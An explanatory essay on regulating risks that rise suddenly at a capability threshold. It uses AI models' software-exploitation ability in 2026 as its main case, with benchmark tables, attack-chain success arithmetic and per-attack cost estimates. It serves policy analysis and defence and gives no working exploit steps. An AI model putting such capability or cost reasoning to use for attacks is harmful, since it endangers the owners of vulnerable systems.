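# Regulating technologies whose risk arrives suddenly at a capability threshold

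## What a threshold risk is and why ordinary regulation handles it badly

A threshold risk is one that stays small until a technology reaches some level of capability, then becomes large within a short time. Quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of particles, pose such a risk. Small ones don't endanger the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets, but a large enough one could break much of it. AI models, the trained programs behind tools such as chatbots, pose another because they are getting better at finding flaws in software. A model that finds only what ordinary scanning tools already catch is of little use to an attacker, but one that discovers unknown flaws in the software most computers run on, and writes working attacks for them, is much more dangerous.

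Anthropic, an American AI company, announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release, gave selected organisations access for defensive work, and warned that others would soon have similar abilities.

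### The contrast with gradual risks

Most regulation of technology grew up around risks that grow gradually with exposure, such as the risk from fine particles in polluted air, which are smaller than 2.5 micrometres. Britain's Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants (COMEAP) advises analysts to treat the link between long-term exposure and deaths as a straight line, and it sees no evidence of a level below which the particles do no harm. COMEAP's *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025) reviews very large studies that follow people for years in Canada, the United States and Europe. A joint analysis of eight such groups, restricted to people aged 65 and over, found the risk of death rising from about 4 micrograms per cubic metre, the lowest exposure in the data. The studies disagree about the exact shape of the curve. Some show more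 harm per microgram at low levels, and the committee kept the straight line partly because the curves differed so much.

Regulators can manage a pollutant whose harm appears early and in amounts large enough to count. Late or partial action still helps, since each microgram removed does about as much good as the one before. With a threshold risk, serious harm becomes possible only once a technology reaches a certain level of capability. Below that level there is little harm to count, and the counts are a poor guide to what happens above it. A rule that comes a year late may miss the period in which most of the damage happens.

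Many new AI problems develop gradually. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, legal scholar Kevin Frazier distinguishes "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let attackers do things that were previously impossible or impractical, from the intensification of familiar problems. Frazier counts convincing fake videos as familiar and AI help with designing a biological weapon as new, and concedes that reasonable people could disagree about privacy. This distinction is based on novelty, whereas a threshold risk is defined by how quickly it arrives. Software that infers an illness from someone's search queries may be new in kind and still spread over years, leaving time for complaints to reach a regulator.

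### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" has three uses in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A threshold can be a level of capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave examples for AI, such as letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, or attacking computers in ways that could cause catastrophic harm. They conceded that it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall. People can usually describe the danger level in words long before anyone can say which score on which test corresponds to it.

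A threshold can also mean the point at which harm starts to rise steeply. This point depends on the technology's capability, how many people have it, what they intend, and the state of the defences they face. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for several weeks before it told the public, and during that time a dangerous capability existed but no one likely to abuse it had access.

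Finally, a threshold can be a line written into a law or a company's policy, which need not match anything in nature. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a daily limit of 65 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles in 1997, according to its *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. Yet COMEAP recommends cutting pollution even where the air already meets the legal standard, because the harm has no known cut-off. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues proposed selecting models for scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them, and mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as a possible figure. Computation is a rough stand-in for capability because, as they pointed out, better data and better algorithms can produce a leading model with less of it. A written line is an alarm level if it refers to capability, sits below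 the danger level and obliges someone to start preparing or restricting.

### Where the regulatory cycle breaks down

Regulation of a gradual risk usually follows a cycle in which someone notices harm, researchers measure it, the interested parties argue about it, an authority makes a rule, and firms comply. The American rules on airborne particles show the pace. EPA's *History of PM Standards* begins in 1971 with a standard for all suspended particles. The agency narrowed it in 1987 to particles under 10 micrometres and added a standard for those under 2.5 micrometres in 1997. Industry groups and some state governments challenged the new rule in court that year. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority in 2001, and an appeals court rejected the remaining challenges in 2002, five years after the rule and thirty-one after the first standard.

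This process is slow, but it often works. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that people who want controls often lose the first round or two but gain ground over time. As the polluting activity grows, its harm becomes harder to deny, and as engineers improve the remedies, cost becomes a weaker objection. Parson counts letting regulation lag and then catch up as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

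A threshold risk fails that condition, and the trouble starts at the first step of the cycle. Observers have little harm to notice before the technology reaches the danger level. Researchers then have no injuries from which to draw a curve like the one for fine particles, so they must test what the technology could do, which is weaker evidence in a political argument than a count of what it has done. The cost of a safeguard is certain and falls on firms that can describe it in detail, while the benefit is a forecast. Delay helps the side that wants controls on pollution, but it doesn't help with a threshold risk, because a clean record looks the same one day before the danger level as it does ten years before.

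Once harm appears, there is plenty of evidence but little time. Warning time is the period from the first usable sign of the danger to the moment the technology reaches the danger level. Response time is the time needed to make rules, fix systems or put safeguards in place after someone decides to act. If response time is longer than warning time, some of the harm will occur before the response is complete, however well the authority does its work.

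Waiting to regulate can still be reasonable as a general habit. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* defends it because many innovations fizzle out, so early rules may be wasted effort, and because rules written before anyone understands a technology tend to regulate too much or too little. Better information alone may also not be enough to make regulators act in time. The European Environment Agency reviewed cases such as asbestos and sulphur dioxide and found that in many of them adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators acted decisively. Sometimes it did not reach the right people early enough, and sometimes decision-makers discounted it or put short-term economic and political interests first. A good early sign of a threshold risk can go unused for the same reasons.

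### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the general difficulty that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) that came out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Marchant's chapter argues that the gap is widening because computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. Laws are also often written as if circumstances will not change. Marchant's example is a US statute that tied the duties of polluted areas to the existing standard for ozone, although it also required the EPA to revise that standard periodically. Suggested remedies include expiry dates for laws, compulsory reviews, faster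 rule-making and specialised courts.

The pacing problem overlaps with threshold risk but is not the same. If a law lags ten years behind a technology whose harms grow slowly, the result is ten years of slowly growing harm. A technology can also advance at a modest pace and still carry a threshold risk, as quantum computing may turn out to do. The two problems are worse together, when a technology advances quickly and its harm rises steeply at the end. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think AI may be such a technology and add two complications. AI systems may have capabilities that even their makers do not know about at first. Governments also need years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and write suitable legal powers. If a government starts only when the danger is unmistakable, they argue, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

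### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulating early is also hard, and David Collingridge gave the classic account of why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. Changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol and smog. By the time everyone could see the damage, too many other things depended on the car. Early laws can also fail because lawmakers don't know how a technology will develop. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US statute on home audio recording that the personal computer made mostly obsolete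 almost immediately.

Collingridge thought control was still possible and advised preferring decisions that are cheap to reverse. Remedies of this kind include keeping several technical options open and relying on many small units rather than a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies. Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's consequences cannot tell how much reversibility to buy. Croy's answer is that knowledge comes by degrees, and that most technologies spend a good part of their lives in a middle period when people can predict some of the consequences and still make changes.

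A threshold risk shortens that middle period. With the car it lasted for decades, and accidents and smog supplied evidence throughout. When serious harm follows soon after the capability, a regulator who waits for consequences has almost no middle period, and has to look to tests and trends for the "something" that people can predict. Control can also disappear faster than Collingridge's argument requires. The car became hard to change because roads, suburbs and jobs grew up around it, whereas software can escape control as soon as someone copies it.

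### Regulators who already act before harm

Some authorities manage dangers they have rarely or never seen. Parson points to civil aviation and nuclear power, where catastrophic failures are too rare and complicated for regulators to rely on learning from them. Regulators compensated for their limited knowledge with strict control. The facilities are few or highly standardised, competent organisations run them, hardly anyone objects to strictness in principle, and engineers can add layers of protection. Biologists likewise accepted a moratorium on early gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s while experts assessed the risk. Parson admits that some of this record could be luck. The comparison with AI is only partial. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, which makes them a little like reactor operators, but a trained model is cheap to run and easy to copy. Parson lists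 AI among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies that are hard to control.

Banking regulation offers a closer precedent, but its use of the word "prudential" can cause confusion. In everyday English, a prudential reason is one of foresight, such as a household's reason for buying fire insurance. In finance, prudential supervision means checking that banks and insurers can survive shocks, while separate rules cover the fair treatment of customers. Prudential supervisors, such as the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, make banks hold capital against possible losses and test how they would fare in hypothetical recessions. When Anderljung and colleagues call it "prudent" for regulators to assume that the next generation of AI models could be dangerous, they are using the everyday sense. Prudential supervisors have legal powers only over financial firms. They can order a bank to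 strengthen its defences against hackers but cannot tell an AI company when to release a model, which limited what they could do after the Mythos announcement.

### Frontier AI and the warning of 2023

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They say "could" because many of their proposals apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks and record what it manages to do. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are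 public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and remove its safeguards. Parameters can also become public against the developer's wishes. Meta shared those of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by researchers at AI companies, universities and research institutes, helped bring the idea that AI might carry a threshold risk into policy debate. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve quite suddenly. The paper cites arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and acknowledges a dispute over whether such jumps are real. Even if they are not, a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them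 all, and its abilities keep growing after release. Customers train it further on their own data, developers connect it to new tools, and users discover better prompts, such as telling it to reason step by step. A test before release therefore shows what a model can do with the methods its testers tried, and the model may be capable of more.

They concluded that rules for particular settings, such as police work or power grids, would leave a gap, because a dangerous capability could reach users whom no sector's regulator was watching. They wanted safety standards, reporting duties that would let governments see into the development of frontier models, and some means of enforcement. They were writing in 2023 about a future risk, and said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that severe. Mythos Preview only partly fits their account. Anthropic discovered the model's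 hacking ability before general release, so the capability did not go unnoticed. But Anthropic attributes that ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, which suggests that a company aiming only to build a better programming assistant could have created much the same danger.

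## How steady progress can produce a sudden risk

The general coding and reasoning skills behind Mythos Preview's hacking mostly grow gradually, but this growth can still lead to sudden danger in at least four ways. Small gains on single steps can turn a long task from nearly impossible to routine. The cost of an attack can fall below what the attacker expects to earn from it. A model can acquire an ability abruptly during training. Outsiders can also discover an ability that a model has had for some time. These have different warning signs, so someone who watches for one can miss the others.

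### Tasks made of many steps

Breaking into a company's network takes a series of steps, such as stealing a password, using it to reach a second machine and gaining an administrator's rights there. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and every one has to work, the whole attack succeeds with probability p<sup>n</sup>. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describe a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses it to test models. For a chain of that length the formula gives:

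| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Longest chain with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 72.5% | about 69 steps |

On a test of single steps, the rise from 90% to 99% would look like a modest improvement in an already good model. But an attacker who needs every step in the chain to work would go from failing almost every time to succeeding nearly three times in four.

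The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete a chain of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. When p is close to 1, the length of this chain is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate per step. For a 50% chance of success, halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% doubles the chain from 34 steps to 69, and cutting it to 0.1% extends the chain to about 690. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the small gain looks like slowing progress.

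The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally hard, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that the model never corrects a mistake, none of which is quite true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

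Researchers also disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need to do the work. A model would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot distinguish between these two views, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk. In Zhao's own experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared,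 largely because the longer version came with longer lists to read. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones. The half-life formula describes the shape of the curve well but predicts particular scores poorly.

Retries can change the result more than any of these corrections. An attacker who notices a failed step and can try it once more raises that step's success rate from 90% to 99%, which lifts the success rate of the 32-step chain from 3% to 72.5%. Restarting the whole chain helps less. Ten complete attempts at the 90% rate give about a 29% chance that at least one works. Hacking is well suited to retrying single steps because, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out, each stage produces error messages and logs from which a model can tell whether the step worked. But these figures hold only if a failure does not alert the defenders and a second attempt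 has the same chance as the first. Often the second attempt has a lower chance, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended all in success or all in failure, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Partial progress gives advance notice of this kind of jump. A test that counts only complete takeovers will show no successes until late, while the average number of steps completed may have been rising for a year. AISI records that average for its simulated network. The failure rate per step is also worth tracking, because halving it roughly doubles the length of task an AI can complete.

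### Costs that fall below the expected gain

An attacker who wants money has to earn more than the attack costs. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, write the expected payoff as p × V − C, where p is the chance of success, V the value of the target and C the cost of the attack. Against a target worth $100,000, an attack that costs $10,000 breaks even if it works one time in ten. An attack that costs $100 breaks even if it works one time in a thousand. AI can both lower C and raise p, so the payoff can turn positive sooner than it would from either change alone.

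Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text or code that models read and write. At mid-2026 cloud prices, that would cost $5,000–10,000 on Mythos Preview, depending on the share of output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and cheaper ones such as Grok or DeepSeek as little as $50–100.

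These are prices per attempt, and the bulletin gives no success rate for the cheapest models. If a $100 attempt works once in a thousand tries, each success costs $100,000. If a $10,000 attempt works one time in four, each success costs $40,000, so the more expensive model would be cheaper to use. The estimate also assumes that every model uses 100 million tokens, and it counts only computing costs, not what the criminal spends on collecting the money and avoiding arrest. Few criminals had access to Mythos Preview, regardless of what they could pay.

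Falling attack costs have the largest effect when many targets are just short of being profitable to attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) observes that small targets have been fairly safe because finding a flaw and building an attack has a high upfront cost, so attackers have needed widely used software to earn the money back. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Once the upfront cost falls far enough, the small program becomes worth attacking too. How suddenly this happens depends on how similar the targets are. Targets whose values vary widely become profitable a few at a time, but if thousands of firms of about the same size run much the same systems, they may all become profitable within months.

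Anthropic measured one case close to break-even. It had two models released in 2025, its own Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, attack simulated copies of 2,849 smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and move money. Each model found two new flaws and built attacks worth $3,694. GPT-5's usage fees were $3,476, which left a margin of $218. Halving the fees would have raised the margin to nearly $2,000, roughly nine times as much, with no change in the model's ability. The attacks ran only in simulation, and an actual thief would have had other costs.

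The expertise needed to build a working attack also adds to its cost. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on this task and expects the expertise required to drop significantly as models of that level spread. Break-even calculations are less useful for predicting what governments that hack for espionage or sabotage will do, because they may accept a financial loss.

Predicting when an attack will break even requires knowing the cost of a successful attack and the gain from each class of target. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks that analysts would price repeatedly, much as statisticians price groceries to measure inflation. The basket would show which stages of an attack were getting cheaper, but it could not predict the break-even date with much confidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025)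 collects earlier estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. One puts the yearly decline between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second. The cost of an attack would fall from $10,000 to $100 in about eight months at the fastest of these rates and in nearly four years at the slowest.

### Abrupt jumps during training

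In both cases so far, the model itself improves smoothly. Researchers dispute whether models also acquire abilities in real jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute by collecting dozens of apparent examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic at several smaller sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI suspected the model's design was the cause, but a Google model of similar design and three times the size later did better than chance.

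Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases on a large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which required the model either to match the answer exactly or to rank the right option first. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability of roughly p<sup>5</sup> (only roughly because, as they note, the digits are not really independent). This is the same arithmetic as in the 32-step attack. When they scored GPT-3's answers to four-digit additions by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above it. Wei and colleagues had already warned that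 exact matching could disguise gradual gains, but thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because some appeared on classification tasks, where a model has no intermediate steps to get partly right.

The word "mirage" is misleading for someone preparing for a threshold risk, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure of harm. A thief who completes 31 of 32 steps may steal nothing. But the argument also gives reason for hope, since a finer score should show progress toward such an ability well before it works.

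That hope holds for only some abilities. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two multiple-choice exams using continuous measures, including the one Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The jump remained, and it came when the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason why forecasts from a few training runs go wrong. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not, and the split persisted under a continuous score. The share of successful runs mostly rose smoothly with size.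 A developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes, so the result can jump even while the probability of success changes gradually.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five small model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and some small ones never gained it. The ability appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

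If a jump has an internal cause, a developer might detect that cause before the jump happens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on a similar copying ability in 30 small models. An internal component that the ability depends on formed about 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The model's overall error gave only about 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and correctly predicted the timing in 19 of 20 new runs under changed conditions. But in a training language designed to defeat the rule, the component formed in all ten models that could never acquire the ability, producing ten false alarms. Combining the rule with an early sign in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms.

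Howe limits the claim to small models and to specific abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. Finding unknown flaws in an operating system is very different from copying a pattern. If the same proportion held for a large model, which nobody has shown, an ability that appeared on day 100 of training would give its first sign around day 84. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that internal changes can precede visible ones. But researchers have usually worked out what to measure by studying a finished model and then looking back through its training. For now, the best precaution against such a jump is repeated testing during training, which only the developer can do or allow.

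### Jumps in what outsiders can see

An ability can also seem to arrive suddenly because nobody outside had tested for it properly. Every test of an AI agent limits the number of tokens the model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task let the leading models complete much longer hacking tasks. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and most worrying ones first.

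A small token budget can also distort the trend, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in coding, hacking and mathematics. On a set of health questions, scores levelled off within the usual budget. Testers can also run out of hard tasks. AISI's longest narrow hacking task would take a person 12 hours. Once two models from spring 2026 succeeded at the longest tasks almost every time, the institute could no longer place a firm upper limit on their ability.

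Better methods of using a model can have the same effect as a larger budget. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, improved results only in models above a certain size. Those models could have benefited from the method before anyone thought of it. Further training can also improve results. Sinha and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps of their adding task in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while the version trained to reason before answering completed more than a hundred.

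A developer may also have a model that outsiders don't know about, as Anthropic did before it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues report that shares in several cyber security firms fell sharply on the news, which suggests that investors had not expected it.

Outsiders cannot learn about an unreleased model from trends in public test scores. They find out in time only if the developer tells them or lets them test it. Hidden ability in a released model is easier to find. If the model's score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the score is a minimum estimate of its ability, and AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. Testers can also retest older models whenever a new method appears.

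### Choosing what to watch

Nobody can track every ability this closely. One way to choose which to track is to separate new capabilities from old problems that have intensified, as Frazier does in The Regulatory Review. Frazier also counts a capability as new if only a few well-resourced actors had it before. Frazier wants regulators to concentrate on these capability leaps, including AI hacking, and leave the rest to existing law with modest changes. Frazier admits that privacy is a disputable case. The argument for calling it a leap is that a company can now infer a pregnancy from someone's purchases, which creates personal data that the customer never agreed to share. Frazier therefore recommends the test as a guide rather than a strict classification.

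Falling costs make many more cases borderline. Extorting money by locking up a victim's files is an old crime, but if it becomes cheap enough to use against small firms, they face an attack that used to be impractical. Because the test is for novelty rather than speed, a familiar crime close to its break-even point belongs on the list too.

When an ability does seem to have jumped, more than one cause may be at work. These questions help to separate them:

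- Does an older model succeed when testers give it a larger budget or newer tools? If so, the ability was there before anyone saw it. Watch the testing methods, and ask developers what their unreleased models can do.
- Did earlier models get further and further through the task without finishing it? Small gains are adding up over many steps. Watch the failure rate per step and the average number of steps completed.
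- Could earlier models already do it, but at a price that no attacker would pay? Watch the cost of each successful attack against the likely gain from each kind of target.
- Do earlier models still show no progress when testers give partial credit, a large budget and many more questions? A real jump in training is then the likeliest explanation. Ask the developer to test at intervals during training and to report what it finds.

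## Did AI hacking ability jump in 2026?

Hacking is the best measured of the AI abilities that might carry a threshold risk, so it is a good case for learning to recognise a jump. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI called it "a step up" in a field that was "already rapidly improving", in an assessment that OODA Loop reprinted as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

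Both descriptions could be right. The model might have broken the trend set by earlier models by scoring well above it. It might have followed a trend that was already steep. Or ability might have risen smoothly until models could finish a whole attack, at which point the results changed abruptly. Telling these apart requires earlier models' scores on the same test and an estimate of how far a model can stray from the trend by chance. The choice of comparison also matters, since a new model can be far ahead of its maker's last one but only a little ahead of a rival's.

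### Seven months ahead of the trend

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index. Any single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Scores on the index had followed a straight line since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a score the trend would have predicted for November. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, was 2–3 months ahead.

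These estimates are rough, with 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Even the low end puts Mythos Preview above the trend, but the two intervals overlap, so the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the central figures suggest. Epoch AI also had to take many scores from developers' own reports or read them off published charts. Some tests count only the first attempt, while others give credit if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds.

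Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources: the ExploitGym and ExploitBench collections of exploitation tasks, AISI's simulated networks, and Anthropic's own test on smart contracts. Epoch AI's finding therefore already includes results from ExploitGym and AISI, so they don't confirm it independently.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed part of this disagreement to confusion between versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Other comparisons relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, so the results could not show a difference in ability.

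### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed progress both in finding flaws in a program's code and in exploiting them, which means using a flaw to make the program do something its owner never authorised. Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploitation. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that still left the best models much room to improve.

The closest substitute is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in open-source programs. The lowest grade of success is causing a crash. Mythos Preview did so 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5, the successor released in June. This is a clear improvement, but much smaller than in the exploitation tests. The number of serious flaws on record rose steeply after April, but so did spending on the search, because Anthropic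 had promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

AISLE, a security start-up, produced evidence for that view. It reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. This weakens the idea that only a model as capable as Mythos Preview could find such flaws. But recognising a flaw in a published example is easier than finding an unknown one in an entire operating system. AISLE's result is also not evidence about whether small models could exploit the flaws.

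The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on its code before Mythos Preview was tried on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. But a single library is weak evidence, especially one that so many people have searched, since it may have had few flaws left to find.

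Anthropic's partners, who had received free credits and were not neutral, were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had not uncovered new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages over its predecessors in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both come partly from its skill at exploitation, because building a working attack shows that the flaw is real. Both also save time for the people who have to check every report.

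### Counting working exploits

The case for a jump is strongest in exploitation. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 flaws from real software. Of these, 520 came from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Each agent received a description of a flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn them into an attack that ran unauthorised code. As proof, the agent had to retrieve a secret string it could not reach legitimately. AI judges then checked that it had used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

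The researchers ran the main test with the developers' safety filters off and the software's standard defences disabled. They then repeated each agent's successes with the defences on.

| Model | Exploits of the assigned flaw, defences off | Of these, successful with defences on | Break-ins through any flaw, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
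| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, but only about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 exploited three-quarters as many as Mythos Preview. When successful break-ins through other flaws are also counted, the two models are nearly level. On the Linux kernel, which the researchers consider the hardest of the three targets, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview 22 to 12.

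The differences between models grew when the defences were on. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 rose from about 3:1 to 15:1, although the models were the same. GPT-5.4 succeeded only three times with the defences on, so the second ratio is imprecise. But the wider gap fits how attacks with many steps work, since each extra obstacle reduces a weaker model's chance of success by a larger proportion than a stronger model's. The apparent size of a jump in ability therefore depends on how hard the test is.

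Other features of the test also affected the scores. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, which may have helped it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than its predecessor largely because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up, so the test measures persistence as well as skill. The two-hour limit lowered Mythos Preview's score. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Some of the 898 flaws also cannot lead to a working attack. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% could with defences off, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on around 27% of the exploitable flaws.

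### Was Anthropic catching up?

A company that has fallen behind can break its own trend just by catching up with its rivals. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued this way about Mythos Preview's general ability. He placed the model on a public scale that covers many companies, where it looked less exceptional than on Anthropic's own chart. His rescaling was rough, and at least one older model's score on his graph differs from the published figure.

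Anthropic's chart shows a break from the earlier trend. On the company's own measure of general capability, its leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was within the margin of error of the trend. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its position doesn't mean that progress at the frontier had slowed, but it does show that the gain had not yet reached the rest of Anthropic's models.

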